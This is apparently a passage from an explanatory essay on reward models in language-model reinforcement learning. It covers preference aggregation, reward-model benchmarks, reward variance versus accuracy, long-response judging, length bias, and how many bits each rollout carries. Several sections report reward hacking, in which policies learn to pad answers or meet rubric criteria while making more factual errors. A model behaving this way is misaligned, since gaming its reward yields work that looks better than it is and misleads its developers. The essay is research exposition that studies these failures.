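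The loss is lowest when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so the response with more wins gets the higher score. Here the detailed answer scores 0.3 above the short one, so the reward model predicts that 58% of labelers prefer the detailed answer, although only 40% do. More data of the same kind would not correct this, because the model gives each response one score and cannot represent two groups of people.

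The Borda count, an 18th-century voting method, ranks options by their average share of wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), cited by Wang and colleagues, showed that Bradley-Terry training implicitly ranks responses this way when the data comes from people with different preferences.

Wang and colleagues' reward model produces many possible scores for a response instead of one, so it can represent a response that some people love and others hate. Its scores formed separate clusters for 63.2% of responses with polarized human helpfulness ratings, compared with 37.6% of responses whose ratings were close together. The spread of scores also helps identify unreliable decisions. On one benchmark's helpfulness pairs, discarding the 30% of decisions about which the model was least certain raised accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1%. A policy gradient still requires a single number, so someone has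 to decide how to combine the scores.

Reward models also disagree with each other. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same settings on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons. The ten gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. Some of this spread is probably harmless, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, and the constant can differ between models. The spread in the score gaps between responses would better measure how much the models disagree.

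### What do benchmarks measure?

Benchmark designers can avoid much of this disagreement by choosing questions on which one answer is demonstrably better. A method from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores 85.1 out of 100 on *RewardBench 2*. The highest score in the benchmark paper is 84.1, from a trained reward model released in July 2025, a month after the benchmark.

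The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of them are previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of the domains, the reward model scores four responses and gets credit only if the single correct one scores highest, so random guessing gives 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The model must score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favoring one right answer over another. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

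| Scorer | Kind | Overall | Precise instructions | Math | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues' method | Language model with rubrics and code checks | 85.1 | 71.0 | 88.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Trained reward model | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model as judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Trained reward model | 76.7 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

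The precise-instructions domain tests requirements such as "Answer without the letter u". Most of the trained reward models among the benchmark paper's top scorers scored below 50 on it, although a few lines of code could check such a rule perfectly. In Weng and colleagues' method, language models write weighted criteria for each prompt before training, along with small programs to check any requirement that code can verify. The reward is the average of the criteria score, the share of programs passed and an overall rating from a language model. With the same judge model, adding the criteria and programs raised the score on precise instructions from 61.8 to 71.0.

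Programs also determined which of the benchmark's responses follow the instructions, so a method with code checks has an advantage here that it wouldn't have on questions of tone or judgment. This domain has only 160 prompts, so a score of 66.3 has a standard error of almost four points. The overall score has a standard error of about one point, as large as the difference between 85.1 and 84.1.

Scores on other benchmarks have risen much faster. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can tell right answers from subtly wrong ones when their style varies. Each hard pair has a plain correct answer and a more elaborate wrong one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 49.3 on these pairs, slightly worse than guessing. The best model in the newer V2 series, which is the same size, scores 93.5.

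But accuracy depends heavily on what counts as the right answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers to personal questions about subjects such as art and lifestyle. In each pair, one answer follows criteria that matter to the particular user, and the other is designed to avoid them. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 92.8 on RM-Bench overall, gets only 67% to 72% on this benchmark. The highest accuracy in any domain was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on lifestyle questions.

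Ma and colleagues attribute the low scores to a failure to capture individual preferences, but the main test gives the reward models no information about the user. They probably still beat guessing because what one user wants is often what most people want. The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general. Human raters gave them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. A result of 76% is therefore mostly evidence of how well general quality can predict an individual's choice.

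### Does a better score predict better training?

More accurate reward models tend to do better at best-of-n sampling, which means picking the best of several responses. In *RewardBench 2*, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

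The relationship was much weaker when the same language model was trained as the policy using PPO with 17 different reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Direct preference optimization on the data the team used to train its own reward models raised this to 60.3. PPO with very poor reward models gave lower results than that, but reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies at about the same level, as long as they were a good match for the policy.

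Some reward models with high benchmark scores hardly improved the policy at all. They had started from a different model than the policy had, and even a small difference could be enough. The policy was the Allen Institute for AI's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, while some of the unsuccessful reward models started from Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same base model. Performance also dropped when a reward model's training prompts differed from those in the PPO run. Changing the weight of the KL penalty did not close the gap. *RewardBench 2* therefore advises developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own policy's starting model, rather than download the reward model itself.

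Best-of-n uses scores only to rank responses from a policy that never changes. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. PPO also depends on how far apart the scores are. It changes the policy too, so the reward model soon has to score responses unlike those in any benchmark.

Ma and colleagues report a result more favorable to benchmarks. They used PPO to train a policy with each reward model, then ranked the reward models by how well the policies served individual users. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.37 with accuracy on their benchmark, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier sets of personalized comparisons. With more weight on the top of the ranking, the correlation was 0.48. They conclude that their benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy.

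The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The comparison has only six reward models, and a random ordering of six would reach a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, but these reflect the number of test questions and don't account for the small number of reward models. The policy also had only 0.5 billion parameters.

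In an even smaller comparison, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with each of three reward models, whose average benchmark scores were 62.3, 64.3 and 66.2. The resulting policies scored 71.5, 73.6 and 74.8 on a test of conversation, in the same order as their reward models. Three models are weak evidence, but higher accuracy does sometimes go along with better training.

### A perfect ranking with almost nothing to learn from

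Razin and colleagues offer an explanation for why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the policy gradient depends on the distances between them. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the responses that the policy is likely to write:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big]=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

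Here $\bar r$ is the average score for the prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses. Reward variance is a property of the reward model and the policy, so unlike gradient noise, it doesn't change with the number of rollouts.

Suppose a policy answers the question about South Africa's president with "Cyril Ramaphosa" half of the time and "Jacob Zuma" the other half, and almost never writes gibberish. One reward model gives Ramaphosa 1, Zuma 0.98 and gibberish −1. It ranks every pair correctly, but the gradient on the logit of the Ramaphosa answer is only 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005. A second reward model gives Ramaphosa 1, Zuma −1 and gibberish 0. It wrongly ranks gibberish above Zuma, but this does no harm because the policy almost never writes gibberish. With this model, the gradient is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, a hundred times as large.

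Both reward models score answers from −1 to 1, but the accurate one uses nearly all of that range to separate sensible answers from nonsense, a distinction the policy can already make.

The link between variance and the gradient is easiest to see if each response has its own logit. The gradient for response $y$ is then $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, and its squared length is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y)-\bar r)^2\;\le\;\sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)^2=\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]$$

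because no probability exceeds 1. The gradient can therefore never be longer than the standard deviation of the rewards. When the variance is near zero, the objective is almost flat around the current policy, so a small change in any direction barely affects the expected reward.

A flat starting point would not matter much if the gradient grew quickly after the first few steps. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't, because the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the gradient. For a language model that writes one token at a time, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

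$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start of training and the outer average is over the training prompts. The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum length of a response and the network itself. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result holds for any measure of reward, so the quality that people actually care about also rises slowly.

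The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee fast progress. It also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

Two further theorems use the simplified policy with one logit per response. In one, training with a perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to improve true quality, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one improves it quickly. For example, a reward model could score the best response far above the rest but rank all the others in reverse. With $N$ responses, it orders only $N-1$ of the $N(N-1)/2$ pairs correctly, an accuracy of $2/N$. For $10^{5107}$ possible responses, this is practically zero, but the policy still learns to write the best one.

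The other theorem shows that the best reward model can depend on the policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to one good response, and a second gives a high score only to a different good response. A policy that often writes the first response but almost never the second gets nearly the same score from the second reward model for everything it writes, so it learns almost nothing from that model. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes the second response but almost never the first. A benchmark that gives each reward model one score for all policies can't show which reward model is best for a particular policy.

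This problem is less severe with GRPO, whose rescaling would give both reward models in the president example the same advantages. But rescaling doesn't make the scores more reliable, and an error of 0.02 is enough to erase the accurate model's preference for Ramaphosa. Razin and colleagues ran their main experiment with RLOO, which does not rescale.

### Testing variance against accuracy

The experiment needed a known true reward, which would be expensive to get from human preferences, so Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgments. They used 80% of the prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, to train new reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, and the other 20% for reinforcement learning. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, after supervised fine-tuning.

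They trained five reward models on different proportions of on-policy responses, which come from the policy in training, and off-policy responses, which come from elsewhere, here the various models behind UltraFeedback. The share of prompts with on-policy pairs was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores, so that it still ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses nearly equal scores. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

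| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Of the five trained reward models, the one trained only on off-policy pairs was the most accurate on other models' responses and the least accurate on the policy's own. A benchmark made of other models' responses would have ranked it first.

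Razin and colleagues trained the policy three times with each reward model. After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance, −0.283 with on-policy accuracy and −0.507 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.940. For the first couple of passes, training with some of the trained reward models increased true reward faster than training on the true reward, whose variance was only 0.256.

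The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful, because they come from only six reward models, including the squeezed one, which combines perfect accuracy with the lowest variance and which no developer would build on purpose. Among the five trained models, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together, and ranking the models by either one gives the same order as ranking them by their gains in the reward used for training. We therefore can't tell from this experiment which mattered more. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy can correlate positively with improvement in other sets of reward models.

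Only one order of the true gains after the first pass fits the paper's rank correlations. The reward model with 50% on-policy pairs produced the largest gain, followed by those with 75%, 100% and 25%, then the squeezed reward, and last the model with no on-policy pairs. So the reward model with the highest variance did not produce the largest gain, and the squeezed reward produced a larger gain than a model with almost three times its variance. This supports the modest claim that a reward model needs both enough accuracy and enough variance more than it supports choosing reward models by variance.

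The −1/3 power law can't account for the size of these differences either. Lowering the variance from 0.630 to 0.111 lengthens the theorem's minimum time by a factor of only 1.8.

A second experiment used four public reward models and several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that improved true reward the most varied from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and its own scores rose more during training than those of the other three. But it was also inaccurate, scoring 65.4 on the original RewardBench compared with 90.9 for the best of the four, and the policies trained with it did not improve as much in true reward.

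The policies in these experiments had at most 3 billion parameters, and the true reward was another reward model, ArmoRM, which may miss the same errors as the models it evaluates. Training also lasted only a few passes. When it continued with an inaccurate reward model, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. An inaccurate reward model with high variance can therefore be the better choice for a short run but worse for a long one.

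The lesson about on-policy accuracy is probably the more practical one. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback's responses but not on the policy's own were less effective for training and tended to steer the policy in the wrong direction later. A developer can check on-policy accuracy before training by sampling pairs of responses from the policy and having people, or a stronger model, compare them. This takes extra labels, and the result goes out of date as the policy changes.

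### Which errors matter

If accuracy is a poor guide because it counts harmless errors, a measure that leaves them out should do better. Shang, Strauss and colleagues, including Razin, tried to construct one in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). In a policy with one logit per response, each logit rises at the rate $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, so a wrong score has almost no effect if the policy rarely produces the response. A wrong score also does little harm if it is below the current average and the response isn't one of the best, since the policy will move away from that response anyway.

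Some errors help training, such as scoring a mediocre response too low when it is much more likely than the best one. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. With these true rewards, the logit of the best response rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and that of the mediocre response at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as fast. The policy first learns to produce the mediocre response, and once it produces little else, the gradient is so small that switching to the best response can take very long.

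If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average reward falls to −0.98. The best response's logit now rises at a rate of 0.020, while the mediocre one's falls slightly, so the reward model's mistake moves the policy directly toward the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that such a mistake can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time when the best response starts out rare enough. Conversely, a bad response with a mediocre score can delay training for just as long, even if the reward model correctly ranks it below the best one.

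They used this analysis to define a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't penalize a wrong ranking when all the worse responses score below the policy's current average. To test it, they trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each, again treating a reward model's scores as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations remained below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help, which is surprising if errors on rare responses are harmless.

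These correlations cover more reward models and policies than Razin and colleagues' main experiment, so they are better evidence that no accuracy score yet identifies the best reward model for a given run. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion for reward models that write out a judgment. It tested them on creative writing with policies of up to 8 billion parameters and found that overtraining them for accuracy on a fixed test set can make them less useful as rewards.

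## What can a single score say about a long response?

Huang, He and colleagues point out in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) that most benchmarks for reward models use responses of tens to hundreds of tokens. Policies now often generate thousands. At that length a reward model can miss a mistake, and even if it scores the response correctly, it gives only one number for thousands of tokens.

### Reading long responses

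Huang and colleagues collected long responses from more than 15 language models to five kinds of prompt: open questions, questions about retrieved documents, chat, writing tasks and math problems. The better responses average 3,208 tokens overall and 6,182 in math. For math, an answer key determines which of two responses is right, and the scorer must pick it. For the other prompts, the scorer must pick the best of four responses. GPT-4o graded those responses against criteria it had written for each prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed that the best one clearly beat the other three. A scorer that guessed would earn about a third of the points.

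Researchers tested more than 20 scorers, including both classifiers (standard reward models) and generative judges (language models that write out a verdict).

| Scorer | Kind | Overall | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | Classifier | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative judge | 74.6 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative judge | 74.4 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Classifier | 74.4 | 72.3 |
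| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative judge | 73.6 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4o | Generative judge | 60.9 | 73.1 |

A classifier with only 3 billion parameters got the highest score. Its lead comes from one subset, open questions, where it scored 87.5 and no scorer outside its series got above 61.1. It scored only 57.3 on questions about retrieved documents.

In Huang and colleagues' results, reward models seem at most slightly worse at judging long text, though the paper concludes that they are significantly worse. On its long-form benchmark, each of the top ten models scored within four points of its result on *RewardBench 2*. The comparison is rough because guessing scores higher on the long-form benchmark and the tasks differ.

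On math, most classifiers scored around 70%. Huang and colleagues think generative judges did better because they can work through a solution before deciding, while a classifier has to produce its score in a single pass. But the judges' advantage is less consistent than they suggest. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only judge above 81%, and GPT-4.1 did no better than the best classifier.

The judges also got these scores by comparing responses side by side, whereas reinforcement learning usually needs a separate score for each rollout. When the judges had to score responses one at a time, GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6 to 53.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 73.6 to 40.8. They often gave a good response and a worse one the same score, which the benchmark counts as an error. In training, such ties would keep the policy from learning to prefer the better response.

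### Where do reward models miss errors?

In a second test, Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then inserted false statements or harmful phrases into one copy of each response, and true or harmless ones at the same positions in another. A scorer passes if it prefers the copy with the true or harmless insertions. The test has 7,200 pairs, but they ran only two scorers on it, GPT-4o and an older 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier.

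GPT-4o's accuracy generally fell as responses grew longer, and it missed more errors in the middle than at either end. The classifier's accuracy depended much less on length, but it detected errors near the end of a response more often than earlier ones. Huang and colleagues suspect this difference comes from the training data. The two texts in a preference pair start with the same prompt and differ only afterward, so a classifier may learn to give more weight to the later part. A false claim on the first page of a long report would then reduce the policy's reward less than the same claim in the conclusion.

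Huang and colleagues planted about one error per 1,000 tokens, so an 8,000-token response contained eight. The classifier's steady performance across lengths therefore doesn't show whether it would catch a single error in 8,000 tokens, which is harder and probably more common in practice.

### Long inputs are a different problem

Judging a short answer about a long document requires finding the passages that support or refute it. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four generative judges on pairs of answers to document questions and to a synthetic reasoning task. With less than 1,000 tokens of context, most did well, and one was right nearly every time on the document questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50% accuracy, and none recovered consistently at any length up to 128,000.

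Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on the reasoning task at 128,000 tokens. Guessing would be right half of the time, so scores far below 50% can't come from poor judgment alone. Tang and colleagues found that with long inputs, judges often stopped following the required answer format or wrote an explanation that contradicted their verdict, so part of the drop in scores comes from unusable output. The labels are also rough, because they come from automatic measures such as word overlap with a reference answer.

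Training on long inputs raised Qwen3-8B's score on the whole benchmark from 31.3 to 43.9, compared with 40.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But random choices would score 37.5, so neither model is reliable.

These results seem to conflict with the planted-error test, in which a classifier handled 8,000 tokens about as well as 1,000, but the two tests lengthened different things. Huang and colleagues lengthened the response and added errors in proportion, so the evidence grew with the text. Tang and colleagues lengthened the document a response was based on, so the relevant passages made up a shrinking share of the input. Their length test also included only generative judges, and the one generative judge in the planted-error test got worse with length too.

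Newer scorers still have trouble with long records. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested scorers on 1,171 pairs of agent trajectories, which are complete records of a language model's messages, tool use and the results. No scorer averaged above 70% accuracy. Qwen-Plus got 69.96%, a 70-billion-parameter classifier 69.21% and GPT-5 68.54%. On the 73 hardest multi-turn planning tasks, GPT-5 got 45.8% and Gemini 3 Flash 47.5%, no better than guessing, while Qwen-Plus got 68.8%.

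Accuracy in this test was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several scorers did worse than guessing. The judges' accuracy fell more steeply than the classifiers', probably because a judge reads both trajectories at once. I would be careful with the result above 32,000 tokens.

No trajectory in the dataset has more than 30,000 tokens, so it can only come from a few pairs with a large combined length. All of these judges also predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

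A reward model built for one kind of long text can be useful. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained one on the trajectories of coding agents, labeled by whether the resulting code passed its tests. For one agent, a random successful trajectory outscored a random failed one 80.5% of the time, and choosing the highest-scoring of 32 attempts at each task raised the share of solved tasks from 51.6% to 62.0%. The 80.5% partly reflects which tasks are easy, because it compares trajectories across different tasks, but the increase in solved tasks comes from choosing among attempts at the same task. The reward model needed a lot of training data, and with fewer than 5,000 examples, choosing from more attempts could make the results worse.

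### Do reward models still favor longer answers?

People often prefer fuller answers, so length helps predict their choices, and a reward model can learn to reward length even when the extra text adds nothing. Benchmarks may not reveal this bias. In *Long-form RewardBench*, the better responses are on average 467 tokens longer than the others, so a scorer that favored length would gain some points.

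In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) separated length from correctness using grade-school math problems. For each problem, they generated a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the padded versions 477. A reward model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer was padded.

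All five reward models tested had a length bias, but not all in the same direction. A model released in 2023 usually chose the correct answer when it was padded, but did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length. Several newer models were more likely to choose a wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

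Penalizing length during training can also have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using one of the newer reward models and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. Responses became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when they trained without the penalty. These penalties were heavy. If the reward model's scores are log odds, a 4-point gap corresponds to 98% of labelers preferring the higher-scoring response. A milder penalty might do less harm.

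Scoring a response against a checklist still leaves an incentive to write more. In the checklists used in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carry 90.2% of the weight. During training, the share of these criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met among criteria that penalize errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also grew longer and contained more incorrect claims, although this correlation doesn't prove that the checklists were the cause.

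### How much information does a score carry?

Suppose a scorer makes no mistakes and gives each response a pass or a fail. Information theory measures what we learn from the result in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the result of one rollout carries an average of

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is never more than one.

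| Chance of success | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

At a 1% success rate, a success is surprising and carries 6.6 bits, but 99 rollouts in 100 fail and carry almost nothing.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes a policy needs, using small language models they trained from scratch on text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures it is better to try another tool, such as a hammer. They varied how often this switch appeared in the original training text, then trained the models further with a version of GRPO. The models could learn the switch from a group of attempts only if at least one attempt switched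 tools and succeeded.

The model had an even chance of learning to switch when about 35 such groups were expected over a whole run. The chance was one in ten with 10 expected groups and nine in ten with 80. When the training text showed the switch in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement learning made it even rarer. At the 1-in-232 level, however, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four to eight times as many attempts, so the earlier runs at that level had failed because they produced too few successes.

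A pass-or-fail score also can't distinguish one success from another, or one failure from another, which is one reason Shum and colleagues recommend a graded score for coding agents. A 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits of information, but a learned reward model's errors limit how much its score reveals about quality.

We can estimate this limit from the reward model's accuracy. Suppose that the true quality of responses to a prompt follows a bell curve, and that the score is the quality plus an independent error that also follows a bell curve. If the correlation between score and quality is $\rho$, the reward model orders a fraction $a=\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arcsin\rho$ of random pairs correctly, and its score carries $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho^2)$ bits about quality. Combining the two gives

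$$I=-\log_2\sin(\pi a)$$

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to half a bit, 83% to one bit and 95% to 2.7 bits. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the trained reward model that was most accurate on the policy's own responses ordered 66% of pairs correctly, or 0.19 bits. Under these assumptions, its finely graded score carries less information than a reliable pass/fail check on a task that the policy solves 5% of the time.

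Real errors are not independent of the response. Averaging over many rollouts removes random errors, but not a consistent preference for length.

### Which sentence earned the reward?

RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage. Even when the score is correct, training on a successful response therefore reinforces the filler as strongly as the sentence that made it succeed.

Suppose a long answer to the question about South Africa's president consists of 1,000 choices, each between two equally likely tokens. One choice is the name, and the answer scores 1 if it is Ramaphosa and 0 if it is Zuma. The other 999 choices don't affect the score. With a baseline of 0.5, a rollout that names Ramaphosa has an advantage of +0.5, which raises Ramaphosa's logit by 0.25. A rollout that names Zuma has an advantage of −0.5, which also raises Ramaphosa's logit by 0.25, so every rollout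 makes the correct name more likely.

Each filler choice also gets a push of 0.25, but in a random direction. In one rollout, the combined length of the 999 random pushes is about 32 times the length of the useful one. Averaging over about 1,000 rollouts shrinks the combined random push to the size of the useful one.

Eight rollouts would be too few to identify the choice that mattered, because about eight of the 999 filler choices would, by coincidence, separate the successes from the failures as perfectly as the name does. Someone who knew that exactly one choice mattered and recorded every rollout could almost certainly identify it after 18. Policy-gradient training keeps no such record and relies instead on the random pushes canceling while the useful ones add up. After 100 rollouts, the name's logit has moved 100 steps in one direction, while a typical filler logit is about 10 steps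 from where it started.

Developers still use this method to train some agents that work through very long texts. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes an agent whose work on one question can span several context windows, the stretches of text that a model reads at once. Training gives the same advantage to every token the agent wrote across all of those windows.

### The case that reinforcement learning is inefficient

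The philosopher Toby Ord bases an argument about the future of AI training on the small number of bits per rollout in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, a model predicts each token of an existing text and then learns what the token was. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, this provides at most 16 bits per token. Ord estimates about 3 bits for most of pretraining, because a model that already knows the language can predict much of the text.

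In reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward, the model gets at most one bit of information, and only after it has written the whole response. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token chain of reasoning, and a millionth of a bit per token for an agent that writes a million tokens. Ord concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

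When the model rarely succeeds, grading provides even less information relative to showing the answer. Suppose the correct answer to a question is a single token to which the model gives probability $p$. Showing the model the answer provides $-\log_2 p$ bits, while grading its guess provides $H(p)$ bits on average. If $p$ is one in 100,000, showing the answer provides 16.6 bits and grading a guess provides about 0.0002. The two are equal at $p=0.5$, and grading provides more above that. A model that starts at one in 100,000 therefore needs other training to raise $p$ before graded guesses are of much use.

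John Schulman derived the limit formally in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025. A REINFORCE update is the advantage times $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which depends only on the policy and what it wrote, so the reward affects the update only through the advantage. If $G$ is the update, $R$ the unknown reward function, $A$ the advantage and $B$ the number of different values the advantage can take, then

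$$I(G;R\mid\text{history})\le H(A)\le\log_2 B$$

The left side is the information that the update carries about the reward function, given the policy and everything that happened earlier in training. If the score has only two possible values, this information can't exceed one bit, no matter how large the model is or how long the response is.

If reinforcement learning provides so little information, a small number of trainable parameters should be enough to store it. Schulman tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model and trains small matrices that it adds to the model's weights. About 10,000 math problems with 32 rollouts each provide at most 320,000 bits, while the smallest version of LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. That version did as well as training the whole model in reinforcement learning on math problems, but in supervised training, small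 versions of LoRA fell behind when the dataset exceeded their capacity.

Schulman restricts the claim to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict its observations, such as tool outputs, could extract much more information from an episode. The limit is also a maximum, so the model may learn less.

### Why a few bits can be enough

A count of bits leaves out what the information is about. Much of the information in a token of ordinary text concerns details such as which of two synonyms the author chose, while a pass or fail concerns the goal itself. A strong base model has already learned the language and can often do the task some of the time, so it may need only a little information to do it reliably. Ord concedes part of this point, noting that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board has very limited value.

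*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about why small updates work. Nothing in a worked solution marks which features of the text matter, so a model trained to imitate it has to learn them all. In reinforcement learning, the updates from features that affect the reward add up over repeated rollouts and the rest cancel out, as with the name and the filler above.

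Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on a set of grade-school math problems with only 13 trained parameters, or 26 bytes. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper's text gives a starting score of 76%, while its results table lists 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for a smaller one. The average over six math tests is more convincing. It rose from 40.3 to 53.2 with 196 trained parameters, and to 55.2 with all 7.6 billion. However, Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make the necessary change unusually small.

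A simpler example is choosing the best of eight trained models, which conveys at most $\log_2 8=3$ bits about the test that ranked them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that so little information can still correspond to a large difference in score.

In the puzzles of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a run usually learned to switch tools on all nine test rules or on none. In one run, the policy never tried the alternative tool on one rule, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Successes on other rules had reinforced a general skill, so the policy did not need separate evidence for each rule.

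The limit on information is compatible with the success of small updates. Ord and Schulman establish a maximum for the information gained in policy-gradient training, which helps explain why a policy that almost never succeeds learns almost nothing. The results from Morris and colleagues are good evidence that learning need not be slow when the base model already succeeds now and then. But those results concern skills that the base model already had to some extent, so they don't show that one bit per rollout could teach a model a new language or a large body of facts. Ord also suspects that models trained this way will improve less outside the tasks their developers chose, but neither the maximum nor these results are enough to tell whether that is true.

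The argument that a few relevant bits can be enough also assumes that the reward is correct. Schulman's experiments and those of Morris and colleagues used math problems with known answers, so every bit was about whether the answer was right. But $R$ in Schulman's inequality is whatever function produced the scores. With a learned reward model, the policy learns which responses that model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

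A score from a reward model with 66% accuracy might carry several bits of information about the reward model but, by the estimate above, only 0.19 bits about quality. If the reward model consistently favors longer answers, the push toward length adds up over rollouts just as the push toward the right name does. A policy that can learn a math skill from a small amount of information can also learn to pad its answers that way.

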